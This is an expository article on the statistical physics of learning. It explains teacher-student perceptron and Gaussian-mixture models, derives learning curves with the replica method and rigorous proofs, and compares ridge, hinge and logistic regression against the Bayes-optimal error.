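# Teacher-student and Gaussian-mixture models of learning in high dimensions

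## What the models are and why they can be solved

Teacher-student models and Gaussian-mixture models are synthetic machine-learning problems simple enough that a theorist can calculate how well a learner will do instead of measuring it. In a teacher-student model, a fixed function, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second function, the student, trains on the labelled examples. In a Gaussian-mixture model, the inputs come from several bell-shaped clusters, and the label usually names the cluster. Physicists who studied disordered materials worked out much of the early theory in the late 1980s, and mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved a good part of it. The results become exact as the number of examples and the number of input dimensions both grow very large.

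### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, the task is to use n examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y, to find a function that predicts the labels of new inputs. An input is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture. In binary classification the label is +1 or −1, say for cat and dog. The simplest learner is the linear classifier, or perceptron, which has one weight for each input coordinate and outputs the sign of the weighted sum w·x. It divides the input space in two along a flat boundary perpendicular to the weight vector w.

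The training error is the fraction of the n examples that the trained classifier misclassifies. The generalisation error, or test error, is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the same distribution. A user cares about the test error, but only the training error is visible during training.

Most training methods do not minimise the number of mistakes directly, because that number changes in jumps as the weights move. They minimise a smoother loss ℓ, summed over the examples, plus a penalty on large weights:

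Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with zᵢ = w·xᵢ/√d.

This is empirical risk minimisation. The penalty, of strength λ, discourages overfitting, and the factor √d keeps z from growing with d. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) compare three common losses in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*: the square loss (y − z)²/2, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz).

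### Two ways to make the data

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or the rule for labeling one "cat", so we estimate a real classifier's test error on held-out data. With synthetic data, both the distribution and the rule are known, and either the input or the label can be generated first.

Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) set out the standard teacher-student model in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*. The d coordinates of each input are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. A teacher vector w*, drawn once with random weights that are either Gaussian or ±1, labels every input by y = sign(w*·x/√d). The student has access to the inputs and labels but not to w*. Since the student and teacher have the same form, a perfect student exists, and the question is how many examples it takes to get close to it. Noise in the labels makes the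 problem harder. In the extreme case, known as the storage problem, the labels are coin flips, so there is no rule to learn and the test error stays at one half whatever the student does.

In a Gaussian mixture, one first picks the label, a cluster k, with probability p_k, and then draws the input from a Gaussian with that cluster's centre μ_k and covariance Σ_k (the matrix that describes the cluster's width and shape). Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, suggests reading the clusters as grammatical classes when the input stands for a word: the cluster determines that the word is an adjective, and the random spread around the centre determines which one. Cui keeps the length of each centre μ_k finite as the dimension d grows. With unit spread in every direction, a typical point then lies about √d away from its own centre, much further than the centres lie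 from one another. Along the line that joins two centres, however, the spread is only about one, so the clusters overlap only partly. Even someone who knows the centres exactly will therefore make some mistakes, whereas someone who knows a noiseless teacher exactly can predict every label correctly.

The two constructions are easy to combine. Cui's general model draws inputs from clusters and also allows target weights, so a teacher can label clustered inputs. Even so, most results apply to only one of the two settings. Before *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* appeared in 2022, several groups had analysed mixtures with more than two classes, but the teacher-student version was still missing.

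### Letting samples and dimensions grow together

An exact formula for 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions would be too complicated to use. Theorists therefore take the proportional limit, in which the number of examples n and the dimension d both go to infinity while the ratio α = n/d stays fixed. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that no interesting guarantee is possible if the number of examples stays fixed while the number of parameters grows. If both grow in a fixed ratio, one can ask what the error is with half, twice or ten times as many examples as parameters, which is how experimenters often talk about learning.

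Randomness also averages out in this limit. Two independent draws of the training set give students with different weights, but the difference in their test errors vanishes. A single learning curve, which plots error against α, therefore describes the typical case. In practice, d need not be very large for the theory to be accurate. Aubin and colleagues found that simulations with d = 1,000 matched their theoretical curves.

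### Why a few numbers fix the error

A student in 1,000 dimensions has 1,000 weights, yet its test error depends on very little of that detail. Take a trained student ŵ and a fresh input x, and consider the two weighted sums

u = w*·x/√d for the teacher and v = ŵ·x/√d for the student.

Both are sums over the same d independent Gaussian numbers, so u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Such a pair has only three free parameters, two variances and a covariance. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, calls these the overlaps. For inputs with independent coordinates they are:

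- ρ = w*·w*/d, the overlap of the teacher with itself (the variance of u);
- q = ŵ·ŵ/d, the overlap of the student with itself (the variance of v);
- m = ŵ·w*/d, the overlap of the student with the teacher (the covariance of u and v).

Physicists also call these quantities order parameters, by analogy with the magnetisation, which summarises the state of a magnet. If the input coordinates are correlated, the definitions include the covariance matrix, but the rest of the argument is unchanged.

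The student errs when u and v have opposite signs, and Lucibello and Malatesta obtain the probability from a drawing. Look only at the plane that contains w* and ŵ, and let θ be the angle between them. The boundary of each classifier appears in this plane as a line perpendicular to its weight vector, so the two boundaries also cross at the angle θ. Between them lie two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, in which teacher and student disagree. A Gaussian input is equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, so it lands in one of the wedges with probability 2θ/2π. Since cos θ = m/√(ρq), the result is

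generalisation error = arccos(m/√(ρq))/π.

If the normalised overlap m/√(ρq) is 0.9, the angle is about 0.451 radians, or 26 degrees, and the error is 0.451/π, about 14%. A student that points nearly the right way can therefore still make many mistakes. An overlap of 0.5 gives an error of one third, and an overlap of 0.99 still gives 4.5%. An error of 1% requires an overlap of roughly 0.9995. The error doesn't depend on the length of ŵ, because doubling every weight of a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions.

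The same reduction works for clusters. On a fresh point from a cluster with centre μ, the student's sum is Gaussian. Its mean depends on the overlap of ŵ with μ and, for a round cluster, its variance depends on q. A two-layer student with K hidden neurons has K sums instead of one, so matrices of overlaps replace the single numbers. These matrices stay small provided K does not grow with d.

The argument requires an input that was not used in training. The weights ŵ depend on the training examples, and training pushes v towards the right sign on them, so u and v are not jointly Gaussian there. The same dependence makes m and q harder to find than the arccos formula. Aubin and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with a convex loss, m and q converge to the solution of a few equations in a few unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly. Physicists had found the same equations decades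 earlier by the replica method, a heuristic calculation that averages over copies of the system.

The models assume Gaussian inputs, but Lucibello and Malatesta note that inputs with independent ±1 coordinates lead to the same result in the limit. This is because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph are not independent, so experiments on image datasets are needed to test whether the formulas still hold there.

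### The best possible error

A learning curve is easier to judge when compared with the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest error any method can reach given the training data and full knowledge of how they were generated. That knowledge includes the distribution of the teacher's weights but not the weights themselves. The optimal method computes the posterior probability of every candidate teacher, meaning its probability given the training data. For each new input, it then adds up the probabilities of the teachers that give each label and picks the label with the higher total.

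For a noiseless perceptron teacher with weights of fixed length (ρ = 1), the posterior is uniform over all weight vectors that classify every training example correctly. A vector drawn at random from this set has overlap r with the teacher and error arccos(r)/π. Given the data, the teacher is distributed like any other random draw from the set, so two random draws also have overlap r with each other. The average of very many draws still has overlap r with the teacher, but its overlap with itself is r instead of 1. Its normalised overlap with the teacher is therefore r/√r = √r, and its error is arccos(√r)/π. With r = 0.9, averaging reduces the error from 14% to about 10%, so a student can fit the training data perfectly without being optimal. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives both error expressions, the first for the typical student and the second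 for the Bayesian prediction.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Statistical learning theory, the older and more widely taught approach, bounds the test error without assuming a distribution for the inputs. Its basic quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of functions, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) states the main result informally: with high probability, no function in the class has a test error that exceeds its training error by more than about √(VC dimension/n). The perceptron has VC dimension d, so the bound on this gap shrinks like 1/√α.

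As Haussler and colleagues point out, for any class of functions there is some input distribution on which the error nearly reaches such a bound. On a given distribution, though, the bound can be far above the actual error. The Rademacher complexity refines the bound by taking the inputs into account and measuring how well the class can fit random labels. With Gaussian inputs, a perceptron can fit such labels perfectly up to α = 2, so below that ratio the bound guarantees nothing, although a student learning from a teacher already does better than chance. Aubin and colleagues found that at large α the error of well-regularised logistic regression falls like 1/α, as the Bayes-optimal error does, while the Rademacher bound falls only like 1/√α.

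The word "typical" can apply to the student as well as to the data. Among perceptrons with zero training error, *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* distinguishes the generalisation error of the worst one from the most probable error of one picked at random. Both can be calculated from overlaps, so the physicists' approach can also handle worst cases. It does require the input distribution. Haussler and colleagues, whose theory borrows from this approach, list that requirement as a disadvantage of their own theory.

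### From storage capacity to the present revival

The physics of perceptrons began with Elizabeth Gardner's calculation of how many random input-label pairs a perceptron can store, the problem that gives the figure of two examples per weight. In *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*, Gardner and Derrida (1989) moved from random labels to labels generated by a rule. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, credit that paper with introducing the teacher-student perceptron. Krzakala's 2019 lecture slides also list Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) as origins of the scenario.

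Early calculations for a teacher with weights of ±1 showed that the best achievable error drops abruptly to zero near α = 1.25. Smooth bounds don't capture this drop. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) classified networks by how their error falls. Those with continuous weights and smooth outputs improve gradually, along an inverse power law, whereas others can pass suddenly from poor to perfect generalisation. The paper also showed that the number of examples generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights for the error to fall noticeably, which justifies the proportional limit. Watkin, Rau and Biehl surveyed the field in 1993, and Engel and Van den Broeck published a textbook in 2001.

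Interest returned with deep learning. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman had asked why heavily parametrised neural networks do not overfit, and *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models* (Zdeborová, 2021) still listed his questions as unanswered. Meanwhile, Barbier and colleagues had proved the old replica formulas for the Bayes-optimal error, which gave the method credibility outside physics. From about 2018 researchers solved many new cases, some prompted by double descent, the observation that test error can fall, rise and fall again as a model grows.

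Zdeborová noted that the classical solutions assumed independent inputs and no hidden neurons, while a theory of deep learning would need to handle structured data, several wide layers and training by gradient descent. Later work has filled part of this gap, and Cui's review treats autoencoders and attention layers with the same tools. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list solvable settings first among five lines of work that they expect to grow into such a theory. They also prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

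## How the test error of a perceptron taught by a perceptron is calculated

The test error is arccos(m/√(ρq))/π, so calculating it requires the overlaps m and q of a trained student. For most losses there is no formula for the student's weights ŵ, so we can't solve for them and then average over training sets. The replica method finds m and q without such a formula.

In the standard model with noiseless labels, the student minimises

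E(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with zᵢ = w·xᵢ/√d,

where the loss ℓ is convex in z. The penalty on the squared length of w goes by the name of ℓ2 penalty. Aubin and colleagues work through this case, and Loureiro treats a more general one in six steps. With an ℓ2 penalty, some of their algebra reduces to the geometry of spheres.

### Training as a Gibbs measure

Physicists read E(w) as the energy of the weight vector w and give each vector the probability

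p(w) = e^(−βE(w))/Z, with Z = ∫ e^(−βE(w)) dw.

This is the Gibbs measure at inverse temperature β. A small β spreads the probability over many weight vectors, and a large β concentrates it on those with low energy. As β goes to infinity, only the minimiser of E is left, which is the trained student ŵ. The normalising constant Z is the partition function, and the free energy per weight is

f = −log Z/(βd).

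In the limit of large β, f tends to E(ŵ)/d, the lowest value that training can reach. Calculating f also gives the overlaps, which are the values of m and q at which an expression for f is stationary.

Z depends on the random training set, and we average log Z rather than Z because Z is exponentially large or small in d, so a few rare training sets can dominate its average. For example, if log Z equals d for almost every training set but 3d with probability e^(−d), the average of Z is about e^(2d). The logarithm of that average is 2d, twice the typical value of log Z, whereas the average of log Z is still close to d.

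### Copies of the student

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute, while the averages of Z, Z², Z³ and so on are manageable. The replica trick, which Edwards and Anderson brought to the theory of disordered magnets in 1975, connects the two through the identity

log Z = lim (Zˢ − 1)/s as s → 0.

One computes the average of Zˢ for whole numbers s, finds a formula in s, and lets s go to zero in that formula.

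For a whole number s, Zˢ is an integral over s weight vectors w¹, …, wˢ, the copies or replicas, all of which face the same training set. The examples are independent, so the average over the data splits into n equal factors:

average of Zˢ = ∫ dw¹…dwˢ e^(−(βλ/2) Σₐ‖wᵃ‖²) · Gⁿ, with G = average over x of e^(−β Σₐ ℓ(y, vₐ)).

Here vₐ = wᵃ·x/√d is the weighted sum that copy a computes for one fresh input x, and y is the sign of the teacher's sum u. For fixed weights, u and the s sums vₐ are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are ρ, the overlaps mₐ = wᵃ·w*/d of each copy with the teacher, and the overlaps qₐᵦ = wᵃ·wᵇ/d of the copies with one another. G therefore depends on the weights only through these overlaps, and the average over d-dimensional inputs becomes an average over s + 1 numbers. The drawback, as Loureiro points out, is that the copies no longer vary independently, because averaging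 over their shared training data couples them through the qₐᵦ.

### Counting weight vectors

The integrand now depends on the overlaps alone, so one can integrate over overlaps instead of weights, provided one knows how many sets of weight vectors share the same overlaps. For a single copy the answer is elementary. The vectors with overlap m with the teacher and squared length qd form a sphere in the directions perpendicular to w*, of squared radius d(q − m²/ρ). Its volume grows like (q − m²/ρ)^(d/2), apart from a constant factor per dimension. For s copies, the determinant of the matrix with entries qₐᵦ − mₐmᵦ/ρ replaces the bracket, and the average of Zˢ becomes an integral over overlaps of e^(dΦ), with

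Φ = ½ log det(qₐᵦ − mₐmᵦ/ρ) − (βλ/2) Σₐ qₐₐ + α log G.

The determinant measures the number of available weight vectors (the entropy). The other two terms measure how well these vectors keep the penalty low and fit the data (the energy). The sphere argument fails for penalties other than ℓ2, so both Aubin and colleagues and Loureiro keep a second, conjugate variable for every overlap.

Because d multiplies the whole exponent, almost all of the integral comes from the overlaps at which Φ is stationary, and the saddle-point method evaluates it there. Loureiro introduces the method with the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which d spins of value ±1 interact and every pair has the same tendency to align. The number of configurations with average spin m grows like e^(dH(m)), where H is an entropy, and each has weight e^(dβ(m²/2 + hm)) in an external field h. For large d, the value of m that maximizes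 the product of these two factors dominates the sum. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero therefore replaces a sum over 2ᵈ configurations with one equation in one unknown, m = tanh(β(m + h)). The perceptron calculation has the same form, but its unknowns are overlaps, and their number still depends on s.

### Replica symmetry and the two limits

Letting s go to zero requires a formula in which s appears as an ordinary variable. The replica-symmetric assumption gives such a formula by treating all copies as equivalent, so that every copy has the same overlap m with the teacher and the same overlap Q with itself, and any two different copies have the same overlap q.

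The determinant is then (Q − q)^(s−1) · (Q − q + s(q − m²/ρ)). The data term simplifies as well. Each sum vₐ consists of a part ω that all copies share, with variance q and covariance m with the teacher's sum u, and a private part with variance Q − q. For given u and ω the copies contribute equal, independent factors, so G is the average of an s-th power. Dividing Φ by s and letting s go to zero gives the average of log Z per weight:

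½ log(Q − q) + (q − m²/ρ)/(2(Q − q)) − βλQ/2 + α E log ∫ N(z; ω, Q − q) e^(−βℓ(y,z)) dz,

where N(z; ω, Q − q) is the Gaussian density with mean ω and variance Q − q, and E averages over u and ω, with y = sign(u).

The remaining limit is β → ∞. The Gibbs measure then shrinks to the single point ŵ, so two copies end up in the same place and Q − q vanishes. It vanishes like 1/β, and the product β(Q − q) tends to a finite number V. This number says how flat the minimum is: the flatter it is, the further the copies stray from it at a given temperature. The integral over z, in turn, concentrates on the z with the smallest exponent. After division by −β, what is left is

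F(m, q, V) = λq/2 − (q − m²/ρ)/(2V) + α E min over z of {ℓ(y, z) + (z − ω)²/(2V)}.

The trained student's overlaps are the values of m and q at which F is stationary, and F at that point equals the minimum of the training objective per weight.

### The final equations and the proximal operator

The minimisation over z defines a function of ω that also plays a central part in convex optimisation, the proximal operator of the loss:

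P(y, ω) = the z that minimises ℓ(y, z) + (z − ω)²/(2V).

P(y, ω) balances a lower loss against the distance moved from ω, and a small V gives the distance more weight. Suppose ω is the weighted sum that a student computes for an example outside its training set. If we add the example to the training set and train the student again, the sum moves to P(y, ω). The new example pulls the sum towards its label, while the other examples and the penalty limit how far it moves.

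Setting the derivatives of F to zero and rearranging gives three equations for m, q and V:

- α E[u(P − ω)] = λVm
- α E[(P − ω)²] = q − m²/ρ
- α E[1 − ∂P/∂ω] = 1 − λV

Here u and ω are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances ρ and q, and covariance m. Aubin and colleagues write the same conditions in two other forms and show that a change of variables turns one into the other. The gradient of the training objective is zero at its minimum, and the equation with λVm is the component of that condition along the teacher. In the equation with squares, the right-hand side is the squared length per dimension of the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to the teacher. This part comes from the separate contributions of the individual examples and does not improve the student's accuracy.

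For the square loss (y − z)²/2, the minimisation takes one line and gives

P(y, ω) = (ω + Vy)/(1 + V),

a weighted average of the old output and the label. All the expectations are then elementary. Take two examples per dimension (α = 2), λ = 1 and ρ = 1. Since ∂P/∂ω = 1/(1 + V), the third equation reads 2V/(1 + V) = 1 − V, or V² + 2V − 1 = 0, so V = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. It does not involve the labels, a peculiarity of the square loss. The average of uy is the average of |u|, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, and the other two equations then give m ≈ 0.467 and q ≈ 0.316. The normalised overlap is 0.467/√0.316 ≈ 0.831, and the test error is arccos(0.831)/π, or about 18.8%. In 1,000 dimensions this is the error of a student with 1,000 weights and 2,000 training examples, and no training set entered the calculation.

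Other losses change only P. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz), the output stays at ω if yω is above 1, because the example already has zero loss. If yω lies between 1 − V and 1, the output moves exactly to the label y. If yω is below 1 − V, the output moves by V toward the label but doesn't reach it. For the logistic loss, P has no closed formula, but a computer can easily find it by solving z = ω + Vy/(1 + e^(yz)). In most cases the three equations for m, q and V also have to be solved numerically. The usual method is to insert a guess on one side, read off new values on the other, and repeat until they settle. Aubin and colleagues found closed solutions only for the square loss and, when λ tends to zero, for the hinge and logistic losses.

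The equations depend on the distribution of the teacher's weights only through ρ. With round Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 penalty, no direction of weight space is special, so only the teacher's length can matter. Aubin and colleagues confirm that Gaussian weights and ±1 weights lead to the same expression. The distribution can matter in other ways when the penalty favours some directions, as the ℓ1 penalty, a multiple of Σ|wᵢ|, favours vectors with many zeros. The ℓ1 penalty requires six equations and a second proximal operator, which handles the penalty by setting small weights to zero and shrinking the rest. Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala (2020), in *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models*, plotted both cases for logistic regression with teachers that had different fractions of non-zero weights. The curves coincided under the ℓ2 penalty, while under the ℓ1 penalty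 the student did better when the teacher was sparser.

### The steps without a proof

Loureiro singles out two steps of the derivation that nobody knows how to justify directly; most of the others need only extra care. The first is changing the order of the limits. The definition of the free energy takes s to zero and then d to infinity, but the saddle-point method requires a large d while s is still a whole number. The second is extending the result from whole numbers to all s. A function's values at the whole numbers do not determine it, since adding any multiple of sin(πs) leaves those values unchanged.

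Taking the limit s → 0 can also turn a maximum over the pair overlaps into a minimum, because the number of pairs among s copies, s(s − 1)/2, is negative when s lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore yields a stationary point but does not determine its type. In the cases with a proof, the answer is a maximum over some variables of a minimum over others.

Replica symmetry is a separate assumption, and it can be false even where the rest of the method works. It holds for a convex loss with a convex penalty, because the energy then has a single valley and all copies settle in it. It also holds in the Bayes-optimal setting, where the student's model of how the data arose is correct. It can fail in non-convex problems, for instance when the student directly minimises the number of training errors or when its weights can only be +1 or −1. The energy may then have many separate valleys of nearly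 equal depth. Two copies overlap more if they are in the same valley than if they are in different ones, so a single q cannot describe all pairs. Loureiro notes that the assumption can hold for some values of a problem's parameters and fail for others. Physicists have a standard test for failure and a standard remedy, replica symmetry breaking, which sorts the copies into groups and gives pairs within a group a different overlap from pairs in different groups.

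Mathematicians have proved the same equations for the convex perceptron using methods that don't involve copies.

### Proof by Gaussian comparison

Aubin and colleagues proved the equations with Yehoram Gordon's 1985 inequality, which later authors developed into the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. The proof replaces the training problem with an easier random problem that has the same minimum.

The proof begins by rotating the coordinates until the teacher points along the first axis. Each input then splits into a number s, which alone determines the label, and d − 1 noise coordinates, which don't affect it. The student's weights likewise split into a component √d·μ along the teacher and a vector v perpendicular to it. The noise coordinates of all n inputs form a matrix B. The problem is difficult because of B, which has about nd random entries.

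Next, the proof uses the fact that a convex function is the maximum of its tangent lines to write ℓ(y, z) as the maximum, over slopes p, of pz minus a term that does not contain z. Training then becomes a min-max problem, with a minimum over the weights and a maximum over the slopes, one for each example. The matrix B appears only in the term p·Bv, which is linear in each of p and v.

Gordon's inequality allows one to replace that term by

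‖p‖ (h·v) + ‖v‖ (g·p),

where h and g are two random Gaussian vectors with d − 1 and n entries. A matrix of nd random numbers has given way to n + d − 1 of them. The inequality then bounds the probability that the original minimum lies further than ε from any given number: it is at most twice the same probability for the new minimum. If the new minimum settles on a limit as d grows, the original one must settle on the same limit.

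The new game is easy because the direction of v matters only through h·v. The minimising side points v straight against h, which leaves only its length, δ = ‖v‖/√d. The maximisation over the slopes separates into n small problems, one for each example, and each of them produces the minimum over z that defines the proximal operator. By the law of large numbers the sum over examples becomes an average, and the outcome is

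minimum over μ and δ, maximum over τ, of λ(μ² + δ²)/2 − δ²/(2τ) + α E min over z of {ℓ(y, z) + (z − μs − δg)²/(2τ)},

where s and g now stand for two independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is the replica expression F in other letters, with m = √ρ·μ, q = μ² + δ² and V = τ. It also settles which variables to minimise over and which to maximise over. Since λ is positive, the minimum is at a single point, and a further argument carries the values of μ and δ there back to the original problem.

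The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, because Gordon's inequality compares Gaussian processes. It also assumes a convex loss. Without convexity, the easier problem only bounds the training minimum from one side. Aubin and colleagues carried out the argument for the ℓ2 penalty, Gaussian teacher weights and uncorrelated inputs. They expect it to extend to other convex penalties that are sums over the weights, and to correlated Gaussian inputs.

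### Proof by message passing

Another route goes through an algorithm. Generalised approximate message passing computes the trained student by alternating between estimates of the weighted sums and estimates of the weights. Let X be the n × d matrix of inputs. For the ℓ2 penalty, one round of the algorithm as Loureiro presents it amounts to

- ω = Xŵ/√d − V·g_old, the estimated sums;
- g = (P(y, ω) − ω)/V, the pull of each example;
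- ŵ_new = (Xᵀg/√d + Aŵ)/(λ + A), the updated weights, where A is −α times the average derivative of g with respect to ω.

The next round uses V = 1/(λ + A).

The subtracted term V·g_old, where g_old holds the pulls from the previous round, is called the Onsager term. Without it, the sums would be Gaussian only in the first round, when ŵ doesn't yet depend on X. From the second round on, ŵ depends on the same inputs it is multiplied by, and the Onsager term cancels the effect of this dependence on the sums. In the limit of large d, the estimated sums and the teacher's sums are then jointly Gaussian in every round, and two variances and a covariance describe them.

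Three numbers therefore track the algorithm from round to round. Their recursion is called state evolution, and running it requires no data. It consists of the replica equations with a round number attached to each variable, so a fixed point of the recursion solves those equations. At a fixed point of the algorithm, the three lines above reduce to λŵ = Xᵀg/√d with P(y, ω) = Xŵ/√d, so the gradient of the training objective is zero. If the algorithm converges, it has found the trained student, and the student's overlaps are those predicted by the replica method.

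The weak point of this argument is the link between state evolution and the minimiser of the loss. Aubin and colleagues say that they turned to Gordon's inequality because they could not prove this link. Gerbelot and colleagues proved it, using a related algorithm that also handles less regular data. They aimed to prove a formula that Yoshiyuki Kabashima had derived by the replica method in 2008 for rotationally invariant data. In such data, the input matrix is the product of a random rotation, a diagonal matrix of singular values, and another random rotation. Independent Gaussian inputs have one particular distribution of singular values, and matrices with orthogonal rows, which are common in signal processing, have another. Kabashima's formula accepts any distribution with bounded support.

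To make the algorithm converge, Gerbelot and colleagues add an extra quadratic term of strength λ₂ to the penalty and another, of any positive strength, to the loss. Both terms add upward curvature to the objective. For smooth functions and λ₂ above some threshold, the squared distance to the fixed point shrinks by at least a constant factor in each iteration, and the formula follows for this modified problem. If the functions have convergent power series, both sides of the formula are analytic in λ₂, so the formula also holds below the threshold. The replica method also uses analytic continuation, but it starts from only the whole numbers, while this argument starts from an interval of values. Finally, they approximate losses and penalties with corners, such as the hinge loss and the ℓ1 penalty, by analytic ones and let the strengths of the extra terms go to zero.

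The extra quadratic term is necessary because the algorithm can diverge without it. In a test with Gaussian data, logistic loss and an ℓ1 penalty, the algorithm converged without the term at α = 1 but diverged at α = 0.2 until the term was large enough. The more general result requires more conditions. The loss and the penalty must be convex and separable (sums over examples and over weights), the training objective must grow without bound as the weights do, and the average square of the trained weights must stay bounded. Gerbelot and colleagues also assume that the fixed-point equations have exactly one solution, whereas the proof by Gaussian comparison derives uniqueness from λ > 0.

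### Adaptive interpolation and the Bayes-optimal error

The third technique proves a sister formula, the one for the Bayes-optimal error, and does not apply to training with a loss such as the hinge. The two formulas share one replica calculation. If β = 1, −ℓ is the log-probability of a label given the teacher's sum, and the true distribution of the teacher's weights takes the place of the penalty, then the Gibbs measure is the posterior distribution of the teacher. The teacher then counts as one more draw from it, so m = q, and only this overlap and its conjugate variable r remain. The free entropy (log Z per weight) tends to

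maximum over q, minimum over r, of ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2,

and the maximising q fixes the Bayes-optimal error.

Both functions are free entropies of problems with a single unknown number. ψ(r) is for guessing one teacher weight from a noisy reading with signal-to-noise ratio r. Ψ(q) is for a label when one knows the part of the teacher's sum that has variance q but not the rest, which has variance ρ − q. According to the formula, a problem with d coupled unknowns has the same free entropy as many separate problems with one unknown each.

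Barbier and colleagues proved the formula by transforming one problem into the other through a family of problems indexed by a time t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the student sees the original data. As t grows, these data become less informative, while the noisy readings of single weights and the partly known sums become more informative. At t = 1 only the readings and sums are left. The change in free entropy from t = 0 to t = 1 equals the expression in the formula plus an error term, which depends on the difference between the actual overlap at each t and the value of q used there. Older interpolation proofs kept q constant. The adaptive method varies q with t to follow the overlap, so the error term vanishes in the limit, provided that the overlap does not fluctuate.

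The student's knowledge is needed to satisfy that proviso. The overlap does not fluctuate because, given the data, the teacher has the same distribution as a random draw from the student's posterior. This fails when the student uses a wrong model of the data, as a student that minimises the hinge loss does, which is why the restriction is needed. But the proof does not require convexity, and it covers teachers with ±1 weights and a wide range of output functions. The entries of the inputs must be independent with mean zero and variance one, but they need not be Gaussian.

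### Simulations at finite size

All these results are for infinite d. Aubin and colleagues tested them in 1,000 dimensions, using the standard scikit-learn routines for ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression. They covered a wide range of α and λ and averaged each point over 20 training sets. The results matched the theory closely, and the error bars were so small that they left them out of the plots. Gerbelot and colleagues also found close agreement in only 200 dimensions, averaging over 100 runs, both for Gaussian inputs and for a rotationally invariant matrix with a different distribution of singular values. Both groups drew their inputs from distributions that the theory assumes, so the agreement is evidence that a few hundred dimensions are enough for such inputs, but it doesn't show how accurate the equations are for other data.

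## How close trained perceptrons come to the best possible error

Both the error of a trained student and the Bayes-optimal error can be calculated as functions of α = n/d, so comparing them at the same α shows how far a standard training method is from optimal. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, logistic regression is almost optimal. If the weights are ±1, the gap is wide, and over a range of α even the best known efficient algorithm does not reach the Bayes-optimal error.

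### The Bayes-optimal curve

A trained student needs two overlaps, m and q, but the Bayes-optimal student needs only one, since the teacher counts as one more draw from the posterior and m therefore equals q. For noiseless labels and a Gaussian teacher with ρ = 1, Aubin and colleagues reduce the problem to two equations:

- q = r/(1 + r)
- r = α/(π(1 − q)) · E[e^(−t²)/H(t)], with t = ξ√(q/(1 − q)).

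Here ξ is a standard Gaussian variable, and H(t) is the probability that such a variable is below t. As in the general formula, r is the signal-to-noise ratio of a noisy measurement of one teacher weight. Estimating a Gaussian weight from that measurement gives an overlap of r/(1 + r).

The error is arccos(√q)/π. At α = 2 the solution is q ≈ 0.728 and the error is 17.5%; at α = 10 they are 0.981 and 4.4%. For large α, 1 − q shrinks like 1/α², so the angle between student and teacher shrinks like 1/α and the error approaches 0.4417/α.

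Computing the posterior average directly requires an integral over d dimensions, but for Gaussian weights, approximate message passing reaches the optimal error at every α. Each iteration only multiplies matrices by vectors, so it takes time proportional to the size of the data.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression, which uses the square loss and an ℓ2 penalty, has the highest error of the three common methods. At α = 2, the best penalty gives an error of 18.6%, about one percentage point above the optimum. At α = 10, the error is 7.8% and the optimum is 4.4%.

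Aubin and colleagues found numerically that the best penalty is λ ≈ 0.5708 at every α, but had no formula for it. This value is π/2 − 1. The labels enter the square-loss equations only through the averages of uy and y², where u is the teacher's weighted sum, so ridge regression performs as if the labels came from a noisy linear teacher, y = √(2/π)·u + noise, with noise variance 1 − 2/π. For such a teacher with Gaussian weights and noise, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the signal variance, (1 − 2/π)/(2/π) = π/2 − 1, whatever the number of examples.

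The same argument explains why ridge regression improves so slowly. The difference between a straight line and a sign function acts as noise, which averages out at the usual rate for noisy measurements, so the error falls like 0.2405/√α for every fixed λ.

With a vanishing penalty, more data can increase the error, which is 34% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 21% at α = 2. At α = 1 the student has just enough weights to fit every label exactly, but the length of the weight vector needed to do so diverges. The vector's overlap m with the teacher stays near 0.8, so the normalised overlap drops to zero.

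### Hinge and logistic loss

A flat boundary can always separate examples with noiseless labels from a perceptron, so the hinge and logistic losses have no such peak. As λ goes to zero, both give the max-margin classifier, the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training example. For large α, its error is 0.5005/α, about 13% above the optimum.

| Method | Error for large α | Error at α = 100 |
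|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.4417/α | 0.44% |
| Max-margin (hinge or logistic, λ → 0) | 0.5005/α | 0.50% |
| Ridge, any fixed λ | 0.2405/√α | 2.4% |

With the hinge loss, tuning λ barely lowers the error below that of the max-margin classifier. With the logistic loss, tuning brings the error to within roughly 0.00001 of the optimum, a gap too small to see on a plot. This is surprising because the optimal method averages over all candidate teachers, while logistic regression is a routine fit of a single weight vector.

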